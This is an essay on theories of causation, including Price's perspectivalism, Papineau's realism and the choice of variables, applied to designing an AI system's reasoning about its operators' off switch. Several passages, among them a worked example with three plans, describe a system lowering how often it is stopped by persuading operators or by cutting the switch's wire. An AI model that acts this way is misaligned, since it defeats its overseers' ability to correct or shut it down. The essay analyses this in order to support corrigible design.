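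The fall from 30 to 10 per cent in how often operators stop the system could have happened because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has talked them out of stopping it. When the system compares plans, the designers may want it to count the reduction in stops that comes from fewer mistakes, but not the reduction that comes from persuasion. They would have to separate the two effects to know which arrow to cut in the causal diagram. They could measure mistakes and persuasion separately, but they would then need to assume that whatever they did to change one did not also change the other.

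It is even harder to tell what an action changes when nobody has tried it before. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if X has always been 0, nobody can tell whether an action that sets it to 1 also changes how Y responds to X, because nobody has seen how Y responded to X being 1 before the action. Designers face this problem when a system discovers a new option. Their records may show what happened to the switch under every earlier plan, but to treat the switch as fixed under the new plan, they have to rely on their beliefs about how it works.

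## Causation relative to the standpoint of a deciding agent

Janzing and Garrido Mejia's two officials drew the arrow between prices and wages in opposite directions because each could influence only one of the two towns. Perspectivalism, the view that causal relations hold relative to the standpoint of a deciding agent, generalises from cases like this. Perspectivalists reject causal realism but deny that modellers may draw the arrows however they like, because an agent's standpoint depends on what it can do and find out before acting, and the agent can't simply choose these.

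### The agency theory

Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended an early version, the agency theory of causation, in 1993. They held that our concepts of cause and effect depend on our ability to intervene in the world. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, quotes Price's 1991 definition, on which A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective strategy for a free agent who wanted B above all else. On this definition, a falling barometer needle is a sign of a storm but not a cause, because pushing the needle down would not help someone who wanted a storm.

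Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. On one common theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions, so the concept of red refers to human vision. They argued that the concept of causation similarly refers to human action.

Critics object that this would mean there were no causes before there were agents. But the theory of colour does not imply that sunsets were colourless before anything had eyes, because we apply our own standard to the distant past, and by that standard they were red. Menzies and Price said the same about causes. They also thought that agents with greater or lesser powers would still recognise the same causal relations, and that the only real exception would be beings that could think but not act, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014)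 says they were wrong about this, because agents could also differ in their orientation in time.

### From deliberation to the direction of causation

Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, derives the direction of causation from what it is like to make a decision. We can set out the argument in six premises:

1. An agent making a decision treats some matters as open, because it takes itself to be deciding them, and treats everything else as given.
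2. Anything the agent could find out before choosing is given.
3. A causes B if, from an agent's perspective, controlling A is a way of controlling B.
4. People can find out about the past before they act, through memory and records, but have no such access to the future. They therefore treat the past as given and take causes to come before their effects.
5. There could be agents with the opposite access, who would take causation to run from what we call the future to what we call the past.
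6. Their perspective would be as valid as ours.

If all six are true, the direction of causation depends on the agent's perspective.

Open matters include what the agent controls directly, such as the knob on a grill, and what it can achieve through that control, such as cooking the meat. The second premise excludes anything the agent could already know. Someone deciding whether to go to a meeting can't use the fact that they will go as a reason for or against going. In Price's words, "Control trumps a claim to knowledge". Heckerman and Shachter similarly prove that nobody can observe a variable outside the fixed set before deciding. But they begin with what a decision can influence, whereas Price uses the limits on what an agent can know and control to explain why influence seems to have a direction.

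The fifth premise relies on physics. Entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases towards what we call the future, which explains why we have records of the past and none of the future. The basic laws do not require entropy to increase in this direction everywhere. In a region where it increased in the other direction, intelligent creatures would probably remember what we call the future.

Suppose we and one of these creatures consider a space probe that coasts at 1,000 km per hour, from position 0 at noon on Monday to 24,000 km at noon on Tuesday. Its position on Tuesday equals its position on Monday plus 24 times its speed. Now suppose its speed over those 24 hours had been 1,100 km per hour. We hold Monday's position fixed and conclude that the probe would have been at 26,400 km on Tuesday. The creature holds Tuesday's position fixed and concludes that the probe would have been at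 −2,400 km on Monday. The equation allows both answers. In the resistor example, the power supply determined which quantity to hold fixed, but here the two agents differ because each has access to a different end of the probe's journey.

Price defends the sixth premise by comparing causes to foreigners. People on both sides of a border use the word "foreigner" with the same meaning but apply it to each other, and neither side is mistaken. Foreigners are still real, and there are many facts to discover about them. A people with no concept of belonging to a group would have no use for the word, just as Dummett's trees would have no use for "cause".

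Standpoints can also differ in more ordinary ways. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had come. We treat the stranger's behaviour as given because the visit was not a serious possibility. Someone who thought the visit was a serious possibility might judge differently.

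### Circularity and causes beyond anyone's control

Critics also call the agency theory circular, because bringing something about is already a way of causing it. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what bringing something about is by doing it, much as a child learns "red" from samples without a definition. Price now prefers a simpler answer, which is that he no longer tries to define causation, only to explain how people came to use the concept. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire it, but they did not have to think of themselves as agents, so someone describing them can use causal terms without circularity.

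This answers a worry about the meaning of "cause", but Omar and Sofia were troubled by circularity in testing causal claims. James Woodward, a philosopher who also explains causation through interventions, raises that problem using the example of a drug that helps patients only because they expect it to. An agency theory that relied on free action alone would count the drug as a cause of recovery, because taking it and recovering are correlated even when an experimenter freely chooses who takes it.

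Price accepts this and replies that agents can correct their first causal judgements, as shoppers learn to correct their judgements of colour under unusual lighting. But the experimenter cannot tell that expectations are having an effect just by having a standpoint, so the problem of interpreting actions remains.

A further objection is that some causes, such as the plate movements that produce earthquakes, are beyond any agent's power to manipulate. Menzies and Price answered that these cases resemble ones people can manipulate, in ways we can describe without mentioning causes. Woodward doubts this, because a small model of two plates may look right but leave out processes that matter only at full size. To know that the model is similar in the relevant way, we need to know that the same causes operate in the model and the real plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement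 to Causation and Manipulability* raises the same difficulty for Georg Henrik von Wright's earlier agency theory, whose defenders would have to explain how the attraction between galaxies resembles a stone's fall to earth.

Price replies that Woodward also believes in causes inside the sun and must somehow extend his causal concepts to them, so the agency theory can use whatever justifies Woodward's extension. This seems right for the version of the theory Price now defends. But Woodward can consistently appeal to causal resemblances because he never promised to define causation in non-causal terms. The 1993 theory was meant to give such a definition, so this justification is not available to it.

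Price adds a case in which he thinks the extension fails. In it, we can reach a distant region only through two wormholes (tunnels through space and time), and a clock sent through one runs in the opposite direction from a clock sent through the other. The wormhole we used would determine what we could manipulate there and which events would come later. Price sees no basis for saying that causation in that region really runs one way. Someone who insists that it does has to explain how anyone could find out which way.

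### Woodward's charge of subjectivity

Woodward defines interventions without mentioning agents, so a randomising device can intervene just as a person can. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that Menzies and Price made causation too subjective. He wrote that a relationship we can use to change things would exist even if we did not exist, and that anyone who denies this credits people with "god-like powers".

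Price accepts that, by our standards, causal relationships hold whether or not anyone exists to use them, just as sunsets were red before anyone saw them. But which relationships our word "cause" picks out depends on us. He also argues that if agents with a different orientation in time would disagree with us, we are the ones claiming a god-like position when we insist that our perspective is the correct one.

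Woodward also asked why evolution would have led animals to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations. Price answers that "here" and "now" are useful although neither is a feature of the world apart from anyone's viewpoint. A city map can be complete without marking where its readers are standing, but they need to know where they are to use it to get home.

Woodward also objects that experiments would make little sense if the truth of a causal claim depended on the experimenter's beliefs or expectations. Popa replies that the agency theory appeals to a structure of deliberation that all agents share, not to any individual's beliefs or goals, so agents with different aims need not reach different verdicts. She adds that Woodward's own verdicts are relative to a set of variables that someone has chosen. But sharing this structure of deliberation does not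 guarantee agreement. Price's reversed agents also divide matters into open and given, and they still disagree with us about the direction of causation. To agree, agents must also be alike in what they can know and do.

### A machine with a causal standpoint

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, describe a simple machine that meets this condition. It has an actuator that does work on the world, a sensor on which the world does work, and a learning machine that receives a record of each action and predicts the resulting sensor reading. The machine compares the prediction with the actual reading and uses the difference to improve later predictions. Once the predictions are good enough, the machine has a function from its actions to its readings, which Evans and colleagues count as a causal model.

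The asymmetry comes from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. A power source has to keep the actuator and the sensor ready for use, which releases heat into the surroundings, and learning releases more. None of these processes can run in reverse, so the machine can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. The arrows in its model therefore run from its actions to later readings. The machine also has to make some mistakes, because its parts are subject to random noise. Cooling the surroundings would reduce this noise, but a classical (non-quantum) machine with no noise would not learn at all.

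An agent's parts also determine which variables it can model. A machine that can only emit and detect light will model whatever interacts with light and miss everything else. Evans and colleagues argue that machines with identical parts, exploring the same system, should arrive at nearly the same causal model, and that this agreement is a kind of objectivity. Machines with very different parts might arrive at different models of the same system. Scientific instruments extend what an agent can do and detect, but the agent must still be able to operate them and read their output.

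The machine is a theoretical model that counters the objection that agency theories make causation specifically human. It is less useful for deciding between perspectivalism and realism, because it works only where entropy increases in a consistent direction, and a realist can say that this increase gives causation a direction whether or not a machine is there to learn it.

### Whether causal claims are about us

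In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) supposes that reversed agents are possible and asks what their existence would show. She distinguishes several ways in which concepts can depend on the people who use them. The word "here" refers to different places depending on who says it. "The café is nearby" contains no such word, but its truth still depends on an unstated location, usually the speaker's. Other concepts depend on their users only because facts about the users explain why they find these concepts worth having, and claims made with these concepts are not about the users.

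Price's comparison with foreigners suggests that "cause" works like "nearby", but Ismael thinks it is closer to "water". The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a liquid with a different chemical composition looks and tastes like water, and people use it as we use water. Nearly everyone who considers the case says that this liquid is not water, whatever the inhabitants call it. Similarly, "cause" may refer to the relation that guides our decisions. Reversed agents would then use the same word for a different relation, without contradicting us.

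Ismael put the case of reversed agents to students and to friends outside philosophy. Most had no strong opinion, and those who did disagreed with one another. She concludes that we have never had to settle the matter to use the word "cause". People use it competently without ever thinking about entropy, whereas using "nearby" competently requires knowing that it depends on location.

Ismael nevertheless agrees with Price that the direction of causation is not a fundamental feature of the world. She compares it to simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on a frame of reference, which an observer's motion determines. This was a discovery about the world and did not show that people had been talking about their own motion all along. For causation, the frame is a choice of which variables to treat as set from outside a model and which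 to let the model determine. Ismael takes this idea from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal models. For the probe, we treat Monday's position as an input, while the reversed agent treats Tuesday's position as one. The formalism permits either choice, but only the first is of practical use to agents like us. Once someone has chosen, the equation determines the answer.

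In *The practical arrow*, Price responds to Ismael's later account of why we can affect the future but not the past. Price argues that physics can explain how we predict the consequences of our actions, but that a full explanation must also mention that we ourselves are oriented in one direction in time.

*Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (DeWitt 2026) defends a position closer to realism. Pragmatists about causation explain the concept by its role in human life, which some philosophers have thought requires perspectivalism. DeWitt argues that Price's case for perspectivalism depends on an unacceptable premise. Building on Woodward's work, DeWitt proposes that human concerns and practices identify which relation we call causation, but that the relation itself does not depend on anyone's perspective. DeWitt reads Ismael's view as compatible with this.

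The sixth premise, that the reversed agents' perspective is as valid as ours, looks weakest to me. If "valid" means that their strategies would serve them as well as ours serve us, a realist can accept it. But the conclusion requires the stronger claim that their statements about what causes what would be true in the same sense as ours, and Ismael's comparison with water shows how someone could deny that. The case may also be too unlike the actual world to settle anything. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026) warn in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?* that causal concepts that exploit features of the actual world may be unreliable where those features are missing.

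### What a designer can choose

On any of these views, an ordinary machine cannot choose effective actions if it treats yesterday's events as open to its influence. But its designer decides what it can do and find out, and under perspectivalism those decisions also determine which matters are open to it. For example, an off switch that the machine has no way to affect is both fixed in fact and given from the machine's standpoint.

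The division between what is given and what is open can then change while the system's design stays the same. Suppose operators will decide at noon whether to shut a system down. At nine o'clock the system can email them a report that would affect their decision, so the decision is open. At ten it loses access to email, and the decision becomes given. At eleven someone connects it to a telephone, and the decision is open again. After noon the decision is given for good, even if the system does not yet have the result. Ismael notes that an agent's viewpoint changes like this as it gains information and as events pass out of its control.

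Information alone does not turn an open matter into a given one. If engineers tell the system that it has a 30 per cent chance of being shut down, it can't treat that figure as settled while it believes its report could change the figure. Price defines open matters by what the agent believes it controls, so the designers could make the shutdown decision a given for the system by hiding the report's influence, but only until the system discovered that influence.

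When we look for causes, we leave out a visit from the stranger with the antibiotics. We know that a visit would have saved the patient, but nobody at the bedside could have counted on it. The example looks closer to what designers want, which is a system that knows cutting a wire would disable its switch but doesn't treat cutting it as an option. But a system that can cut the wire is like a doctor who knows about the antibiotics and has the stranger's telephone number, and who would have to consider calling.

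A system that holds its switch fixed by stipulation therefore deliberates as a less capable agent would. Deliberating this way is coherent. A doctor advising a patient on what to do at home considers what the patient can do, even if the doctor could do more, because the patient will be the one acting. But when the system decides for itself, perspectivalism gives it no such reason to adopt a standpoint other than its own. Any reason would have to come from its designers' wish to keep control of the switch.

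## Realist accounts of causal structure

A causal realist can accept that the laws of physics contain no causal arrows. The argument that goes back to Russell also needs the premise that nothing besides the laws makes one causal model the right one, and realists deny this. They argue that facts about which quantities vary independently of each other settle which way the arrows point, whatever any agent knows, wants or can do.

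### Independent inputs

Papineau starts from the methods scientists use to infer causes without experiments. Suppose weight and anxiety are uncorrelated among a country's adults, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. Researchers who are confident they have not omitted a common cause will conclude that weight and anxiety both affect blood pressure. If blood pressure affected the other two, or if weight affected anxiety through blood pressure, weight and anxiety would normally be correlated. Papineau asks what causation must be for such inferences to work.

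He argues that causation is a kind of ancestry. One quantity causes another exactly when a chain of deterministic laws leads from the first to the second, and those laws belong to a recursive system whose outside inputs are independent. The system is recursive if we can order its laws so that each one gives a quantity in terms of earlier quantities and an outside input, which stands for everything else that affects that quantity. The inputs are independent if we can't learn anything about some of them from the others.

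Let W and A be a person's weight and anxiety relative to the average, and suppose that each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let H be blood pressure relative to the average, and let e be an outside input that is +5 or −5 with equal probability. The law is

H = 10W + 5A + e,

and W, A and e are as independent as three coin tosses. Whatever a person's weight and anxiety, e is +5 half the time and −5 half the time.

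We can rearrange the same equation as W = H/10 + r, where r = −A/2 − e/10. If we read this as a causal law, blood pressure is a cause of weight and r is the outside input.

| Blood pressure H | Share of people | Weight W | Input r |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 1/8 | +1 | −1 |
| +10 | 1/4 | +1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/4 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| −10 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| −20 | 1/8 | −1 | +1 |

The rearranged equation gives everyone's weight correctly, but it fails the independence requirement because r depends on H. The value of r is always −1 for people with the highest blood pressure and always +1 for those with the lowest. The original equation meets the requirement.

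This reasoning involves no reference to agents or the order of events in time. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) suggests that the chancy quantum events that supply the outside inputs explain why causes precede their effects. If he is right, creatures with the opposite orientation in time would be wrong to call blood pressure a cause of weight. Perspectivalists would say only that the creatures' standpoint differs from ours.

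### Reversed systems that also have independent inputs

The independence requirement is not enough by itself, because a modeller who is not limited to rearranging the original system can always build a reversed one with independent inputs. Here, the modeller can start with blood pressure (H) and give each person a weight (W) with the same sign as H, tossing a coin if H is 0. The modeller then sets anxiety from H and W, tossing another coin where they don't determine it. This system reproduces the data exactly. In it, high blood pressure makes people both heavier and more anxious, which by itself would make weight and anxiety correlated. They are uncorrelated only because weight also directly influences anxiety and exactly cancels this effect.

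Omar had a similar problem with his two normally distributed quantities. The noise was independent both in his model where A causes B and in the one where B causes A. Papineau acknowledges that normal distributions allow this, and he proposes looking at more variables. Suppose Omar finds a quantity C that is correlated with B but not with A and accounts for half of the noise in B.

- If A causes B, then C can simply be another cause of B.
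- If B causes A, a rise of 1 in C raises B by 1, which raises A by two thirds. To leave A and C uncorrelated, C must also lower A directly by exactly two thirds.

In *The Causal Structure of Reality*, a longer draft of the theory, Papineau (2021) rejects a system that relies on exact cancelling if another system fits the data without it. By this rule, A causes B. Omar can conclude this without doing anything to A or B, so he never has to decide which of his actions counts as setting B. This is a considerable advantage over the experimental approach, where that decision threatened to make every model irrefutable.

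However, the rule assumes that the cancelling isn't real, and Omar can use it only if a quantity like C exists. Papineau says that whether the world always supplies such quantities is an empirical question. He also excludes equations that are not genuine laws, while remaining neutral about what a law is. His account therefore depends heavily on its restrictions on which systems count. Papineau (2026) develops the theory at book length in *Causation*. Kistler (2025) surveys the main accounts in *Metaphysics of Causation* and concludes that none gives a complete reductive analysis. A realist can still hold that causal structure is in the world without being able to define it in non-causal terms.

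### Causation before rational action

An agent deciding whether to do A to bring about a result R needs to know how much difference A makes to R. Papineau uses the example of parents choosing a school. Both the school and the family's wealth affect whether a child passes an examination, and wealth also affects which school the parents choose. Suppose that half of families are rich, and that 80 per cent of rich families and 20 per cent of poor ones choose an expensive school.

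| | Pass rate, expensive school | Pass rate, ordinary school | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich families | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Poor families | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| All families | 84% | 53% | 31 points |

The difference of 31 points greatly exaggerates what the school does, because most children at expensive schools are rich and would probably have passed anyway. Papineau's measure compares the two schools while holding the other cause fixed, and then averages over its possible values:

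average effect = Σ P(O) [P(R | A, O) − P(R | not-A, O)].

Here O ranges over the values of the other causes of R. The average effect is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 points. If the expensive school never makes a child fail, one child in ten passes there who would have failed at the ordinary school. The weights P(O) are the same for both options, just as the weights P(K) are in causal decision theory. We must not hold fixed anything through which the school affects R, such as teaching quality, because that would remove the effect we want to measure.

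The example also supports Papineau's view that causation comes before rational action. Some philosophers and computer scientists have suggested that causation just is the special way results vary with actions. Papineau replies that actions have no special way of varying with results. The parents' choice is an action, and it is correlated with examination results partly because wealth affects both. Raw pass rates are enough for someone who only wants to predict a child's result, but someone who wants to influence it has to hold wealth fixed, and to do that they must already know that wealth is another cause.

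Randomised experiments work because assigning schools by lottery breaks the link between school and wealth. Papineau argues that ordinary choices are not like lotteries, so action in general cannot define causation. A perspectivalist could reply that parents who know they are rich can use the first row of the table, where the observed difference and the causal effect are both 5 points. But the parents still have to know which facts about themselves to take into account, and the relevant facts are the other causes of passing. Papineau adds that people and their actions are part of the causal world, so we should expect to explain action in terms of causation, not the other way round.

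### The worldly infrastructure of causal reasoning

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2023), in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, defend a more modest realism. They ask what the world must be like for causal reasoning to succeed as often as it does, without saying what causation is. They call the features that make this success possible the worldly infrastructure of causal reasoning.

One such feature is that many things are statistically independent of each other. The result of a coin toss, for example, is independent of the time of day and of movements in share prices. If everything were correlated with everything else, researchers could not assign treatments at random, since any method of assignment would be correlated with the patients' other characteristics. They also could not work out causal directions as they did for weight, anxiety and blood pressure. Weinberger and colleagues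 trace much of this independence to physics. Gravity and electromagnetic forces weaken with distance, large objects are nearly always electrically neutral, and gravity between everyday objects is tiny compared with the Earth's pull. The motions of two gas molecules are correlated just after they collide, but collisions with other molecules soon remove the correlation.

Another feature is that we can often change one variable without disturbing the others, or find a natural process that does so. Parents pass on genes for different traits largely independently of each other, and researchers use this random variation to study the causes of disease. The gas law PV = kT relates pressure, volume and temperature without making any of them a cause. The apparatus determines which are causes, as the power supply did for the resistor. If the gas is in a rigid box surrounded by a bath of constant temperature,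 the box fixes the volume and the bath fixes the temperature, so volume and temperature cause the pressure. If a freely moving piston under a constant weight replaced the rigid lid, the weight would fix the pressure, and the volume would become an effect.

The large-scale behaviour of many systems is also insensitive to microscopic detail. Someone can heat a gas to 50°C without controlling where each molecule goes, because nearly all arrangements of molecules at that temperature produce the same pressure. If a bulldozer's behaviour depended on the exact state of the quarks inside it, nobody could learn what its levers do, because pulling the same lever twice would be two different interventions with different results.

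Weinberger and colleagues argue that causal reasoning works because these features are present. They can often check this directly, for instance by observing that two variables are independent, and they know of no other explanation for its success. They also point out that claims about the results of interventions tend to survive changes in theory. Later discoveries about how aspirin works have not overturned the claim that it relieves headaches, because that claim didn't depend on any particular mechanism.

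Weinberger and colleagues call the infrastructure that causal reasoning relies on contingent because the world could have lacked it, and some actual systems may lack it. They compare causal reasoning to judging shapes from shading, which works because light usually comes from above. In general relativity, physicists cannot fully specify how matter is distributed without already specifying the geometry of spacetime, so it may make no sense to intervene on matter and ask how the geometry responds. Weinberger and colleagues would conclude that such a system has no straightforward causal description. In their later summary, they add that a law linking X to Y is therefore not enough to make X a cause of Y. Investigators must determine empirically, case by case, whether a system has the infrastructure.

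Papineau thinks the link between causation and independence is closer than this. He compares it to the link between temperature and the average kinetic energy of molecules, which is more than a coincidence. On his view, a universe containing only one hard ball striking another would contain no causation, even though we can imagine the first ball making the second move. Weinberger and colleagues decline to judge such cases. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because if the people, wires and software around an off switch have the infrastructure, there are facts about what the switch responds to.

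### Cancelling, trends, quantum correlations and feedback

Independence is a less reliable guide when causal influences cancel. In an example from Germund Hesslow, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancies, which raise the risk. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 women develop a thrombosis if they neither take the pill nor become pregnant, that the pill adds 10 cases, and that pregnancy adds 50. If a fifth of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and none of those who take it do, both groups have 20 cases per 100,000. Taking the pill is then uncorrelated with thrombosis, although it affects the risk by two routes.

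Papineau once identified causation with patterns of correlation, but he gave up that theory because of cases like this. His present theory locates causation in the underlying laws, which contain both routes even when the totals match. But in a model with only two variables, the pill and thrombosis have independent inputs and look unconnected. Papineau therefore requires that a causal system remain acceptable as we add further variables, such as pregnancy. The verdict again depends on which larger systems count as lawful, so cancelling remains a difficulty for the theory, though not a refutation of realism. The two routes also matter in practice, since the pill doubles the risk from 10 to 20 for a woman who would avoid pregnancy in any case.

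Trends produce the opposite problem, which is correlation without causation. Bread prices in London and water levels in Venice have both risen since 1800, so years with expensive bread tend to be years with high water. Neither causes the other, and they need not have a common cause. Papineau replies that the laws behind these figures link each year's price to the previous year's price, and each year's water level to the previous year's. They do not link price and water level within a year, so the correlation does not come from the kind of structure his theory equates with causation.

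Selecting cases can also create a correlation. In the blood pressure example, everyone with average blood pressure is either heavy and calm or light and anxious, although weight and anxiety are independent in the whole population. Papineau answers that the inputs are no longer independent among people selected by their blood pressure.

Quantum mechanics poses a deeper problem for Papineau's theory. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements of them have correlated results even when the particles are far apart. Ordinarily, if a common cause explains a correlation, the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed. John Bell showed that if quantum theory's predictions are correct, these correlations would not disappear whatever state of the particles' source we held fixed, and experiments have confirmed the predictions. Papineau replies that his theory does not cover these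 results because nothing determines each of them separately. He treats the pair as a single effect of the source. This limits the principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, but the limit matters little outside the laboratory, because entangled particles soon interact with their surroundings in ways that hide the correlation.

Feedback seems to violate the requirement that the laws have an order. For example, happiness and health may each improve the other. Papineau proposes giving each variable a date, so that today's happiness affects tomorrow's health, which affects happiness the day after. The same method works for a thermostat, where the temperature at 9:00 affects how much fuel the boiler burns at 9:01, which affects the temperature at 9:02.

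Indexing the variables by time removes the circle, but a thermostat also cancels the effects of other causes. It replaces the heat lost through an open window, so the later temperature is nearly uncorrelated with whether anyone opened the window. Papineau calls exact cancelling an "unlucky freak", but engineers build thermostats to produce something very close to it. Researchers who always prefer a model without cancelling could therefore miss causal connections in any system that regulates itself. To detect the window's effect, they would have to measure the fuel used or switch off the thermostat.

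### Whether independence depends on how we draw the variables

Whether two inputs are independent depends partly on which variables we choose. Suppose we replace weight and anxiety with their sum, L = W + A, and their difference, D = W − A. If W and A are each +1 or −1, L and D are not independent, because D must be 0 whenever L is 2 or −2. Independence then gives us a reason to prefer the original variables. But if W and A are normally distributed with equal variances, L and D are independent too. We can then write the law for blood pressure as

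H = 7.5L + 2.5D + e,

and all its inputs are independent. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers how causal inference becomes harder when researchers replace one set of variables with another that describes the same system. *Green and grue causal variables* extends his result that two different sets can describe one causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one.

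The realist can reply that both descriptions predict the same effects for any particular change. If a person's weight falls by 2 units and their anxiety stays the same, L and D both fall by 2, and blood pressure falls by 20 on either equation. But holding the other variable fixed means something different in each description. Reducing L by 2 with D fixed means lowering weight and anxiety by 1 each, so blood pressure falls by only 15. The facts settle the consequences of each change, but not whether a designer should hold anxiety or D fixed.

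Independence also depends on timescale. Weinberger and colleagues note that researchers can treat rainfall as unaffected by crops over five years, even if farming changes the climate in the long run. The independence is real over five years, but it is approximate and may fail over a longer period. A claim that a variable is "fixed by fact" is therefore incomplete without a timescale and a tolerance for small effects. A system's choices might have a negligible effect on its operators' shutdown policy during one task and a large effect over a year of similar tasks.

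### Papineau's concession about single cases

Papineau makes a further concession, which concerns particular events rather than general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Suppose that Jane smoked and was exposed to asbestos, and that smoking gave her lung cancer before the asbestos could. Whether she would have escaped cancer if she had not smoked depends on our model. If we include the process by which asbestos causes cancer and let it run its course, she would still have developed cancer. If we leave that process out, we implicitly hold it at its actual state, in which it never produced a tumour, so she would have escaped cancer.

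Papineau accepts that the choice of model can change such verdicts, and that it is debated how far anything beyond pragmatic considerations constrains this choice. In the longer draft, he asks whether any objective principles determine which variables a model must include, or whether we should accept that these verdicts are relative to a choice of background.

This concession seems less damaging for an agent choosing what to do than for someone assigning blame. If Jane had asked beforehand whether giving up smoking would save her, only the model that allows the asbestos to harm her would have predicted correctly. Someone asking whether smoking actually gave her the cancer can be right to hold the asbestos process at its actual state. The two questions have different answers, though both depend on facts about her body.

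### What responds and what counts

Realism clearly supports criticising a system that believes its operators will stop it equally often whatever it does, when its behaviour in fact affects how often they stop it. The belief is false regardless of anyone's purposes, and more evidence could correct it. Realism does not support the same criticism of a system that predicts the effect correctly but leaves it out when comparing plans.

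Suppose a system values finishing a task at 10 and being stopped at 0, and has three plans. Under the old plan, operators stop it 30 per cent of the time. Under a careful plan, they stop it 12 per cent of the time because it makes fewer mistakes. Under a persuasive plan, they stop it 10 per cent of the time, but would stop it 15 per cent of the time without the persuasion. The designers want the system to count the benefit of making fewer mistakes but not the benefit of persuading the operators.

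| Plan | Actual chance of being stopped | Value, counting every effect | Value, leaving out persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful | 12% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Persuasive | 10% | 9.0 | 8.5 |

A system that counts every effect chooses the persuasive plan, and one that leaves out the effects of persuasion chooses the careful plan. Both can use the same correct causal model and predict that operators would stop them 10 per cent of the time under the persuasive plan. The second system uses 15 per cent to rank that plan, but not as a prediction, so the true figure of 10 per cent does not show that the ranking is mistaken.

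Realism still helps the designers because it gives the figure of 15 per cent a factual basis. The figure describes what would happen if the system made fewer mistakes but did not persuade anyone. If the causal structure is in the world, the designers can be right or wrong about this figure and cannot choose it to suit themselves. They still choose whether to leave out persuasion, and they could also have left out the effect of making fewer mistakes.

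Papineau's account of rational action suggests an objection. On that account, an agent that wants a result has reason to do whatever makes it more likely. A system that wants to finish its task therefore has some reason to persuade its operators, and it ignores this reason if it leaves persuasion out of its calculations. But the objection assumes that the system's goal is to finish the task by any available route. Designers who don't want it to finish tasks that way can reject that description. How much a plan would gain by persuasion is a causal fact, and it doesn't depend on whether the designers want the system to pursue that gain.

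## Criteria for choosing the variables in the first place

A designer who wants a system to ignore what it gains by persuading its operators needs a variable that represents persuasion. That variable may lump together things with different effects, as total cholesterol does in the standard example. If so, there may be no fact about what would happen with the variable held at a given value, and a boundary that relies on it is just as indefinite.

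### Total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol mainly in two forms, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. We can treat total cholesterol as their sum. Suppose that a risk index is

R = 0.3 × LDL − 0.2 × HDL.

Raising the total by 10 raises the index by 3 if the whole rise is in LDL, and lowers it by 2 if the whole rise is in HDL. If 4 of the 10 are LDL and 6 are HDL, the index doesn't change. If LDL rises by 10 and HDL falls by 10, the total stays the same but the index rises by 5.

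Suppose designers program a diet recommender to hold each patient's total cholesterol fixed. One diet raises HDL by 10 and doesn't change LDL. If the program uses the change in HDL and subtracts HDL from the fixed total to get LDL, it calculates that LDL falls by 10. If it uses the change in LDL and gets HDL by subtraction, it calculates that neither changes.

| Calculation | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in index |
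|---|---|---|---|
| What the diet actually does | 0 | +10 | −2 |
| Total fixed, HDL counted | −10 | +10 | −5 |
| Total fixed, LDL counted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designers' instruction allows both calculations, although one makes the diet look excellent and the other makes it look useless. If the designers had told the program to hold LDL fixed, or to hold HDL fixed, it would have had only one calculation to make.

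Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe a hypothetical population in which each form of cholesterol is either low or high. The total is medium when exactly one is high. The risks of heart disease are as follows.

| | LDL low | LDL high |
|---|---|---|
| HDL low | 40% (total low) | 80% (total medium) |
| HDL high | 10% (total medium) | 30% (total high) |

Setting someone's total to medium therefore gives them a risk of either 10 or 80 per cent. By Spirtes and Scheines's figures for how common each level is, about 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease, although neither way of having a medium total carries that risk. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. It would show the effect of whatever mixture of LDL and HDL the researchers' drug produced, and they could not tell from the results that another drug could reach the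 same total and do the opposite. Standard methods for inferring causes from observations can also go wrong here, because they would conclude that changing the total has no effect on a second disease that HDL causes, which is false if the change is in HDL. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguity, that conclusion becomes "can't tell".

In a contrasting case, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. It is 10 per cent when the total is low, 30 per cent when it is medium and 80 per cent when it is high. Setting the total to medium now gives a risk of 30 per cent, regardless of the method. The total is then a good variable for studying heart disease, but still a bad one for studying the disease that HDL causes. Casini et al. (2021) add that whether a variable is well-defined also depends on which other variables are in the model.

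### Twenty-four hours

Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a person whose hours of work, exercise, sleep and other activities sum to 24 each day. Nobody can change one of the four while the rest stay fixed. Suppose each hour of sleep adds 3 points to a health index, each hour of exercise adds 2, each hour of work subtracts 1, and other activities make no difference. An extra hour of exercise then changes the index by +3 if it replaces work, +2 if it replaces other activities, and −1 if it replaces sleep.

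This constraint follows from how we defined the variables, so no engineer could remove it as they could disconnect a thermostat. Ordinary causal models can't represent such constraints. If we drew an arrow from the person's decision to each of the four activities, the diagram would allow the person to spend seven hours on each, or 28 hours in a day. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also ask whether someone who exercises more and works less has intervened on exercise or on work. The answer might depend on the person's intention, but people don't always understand their own motives.

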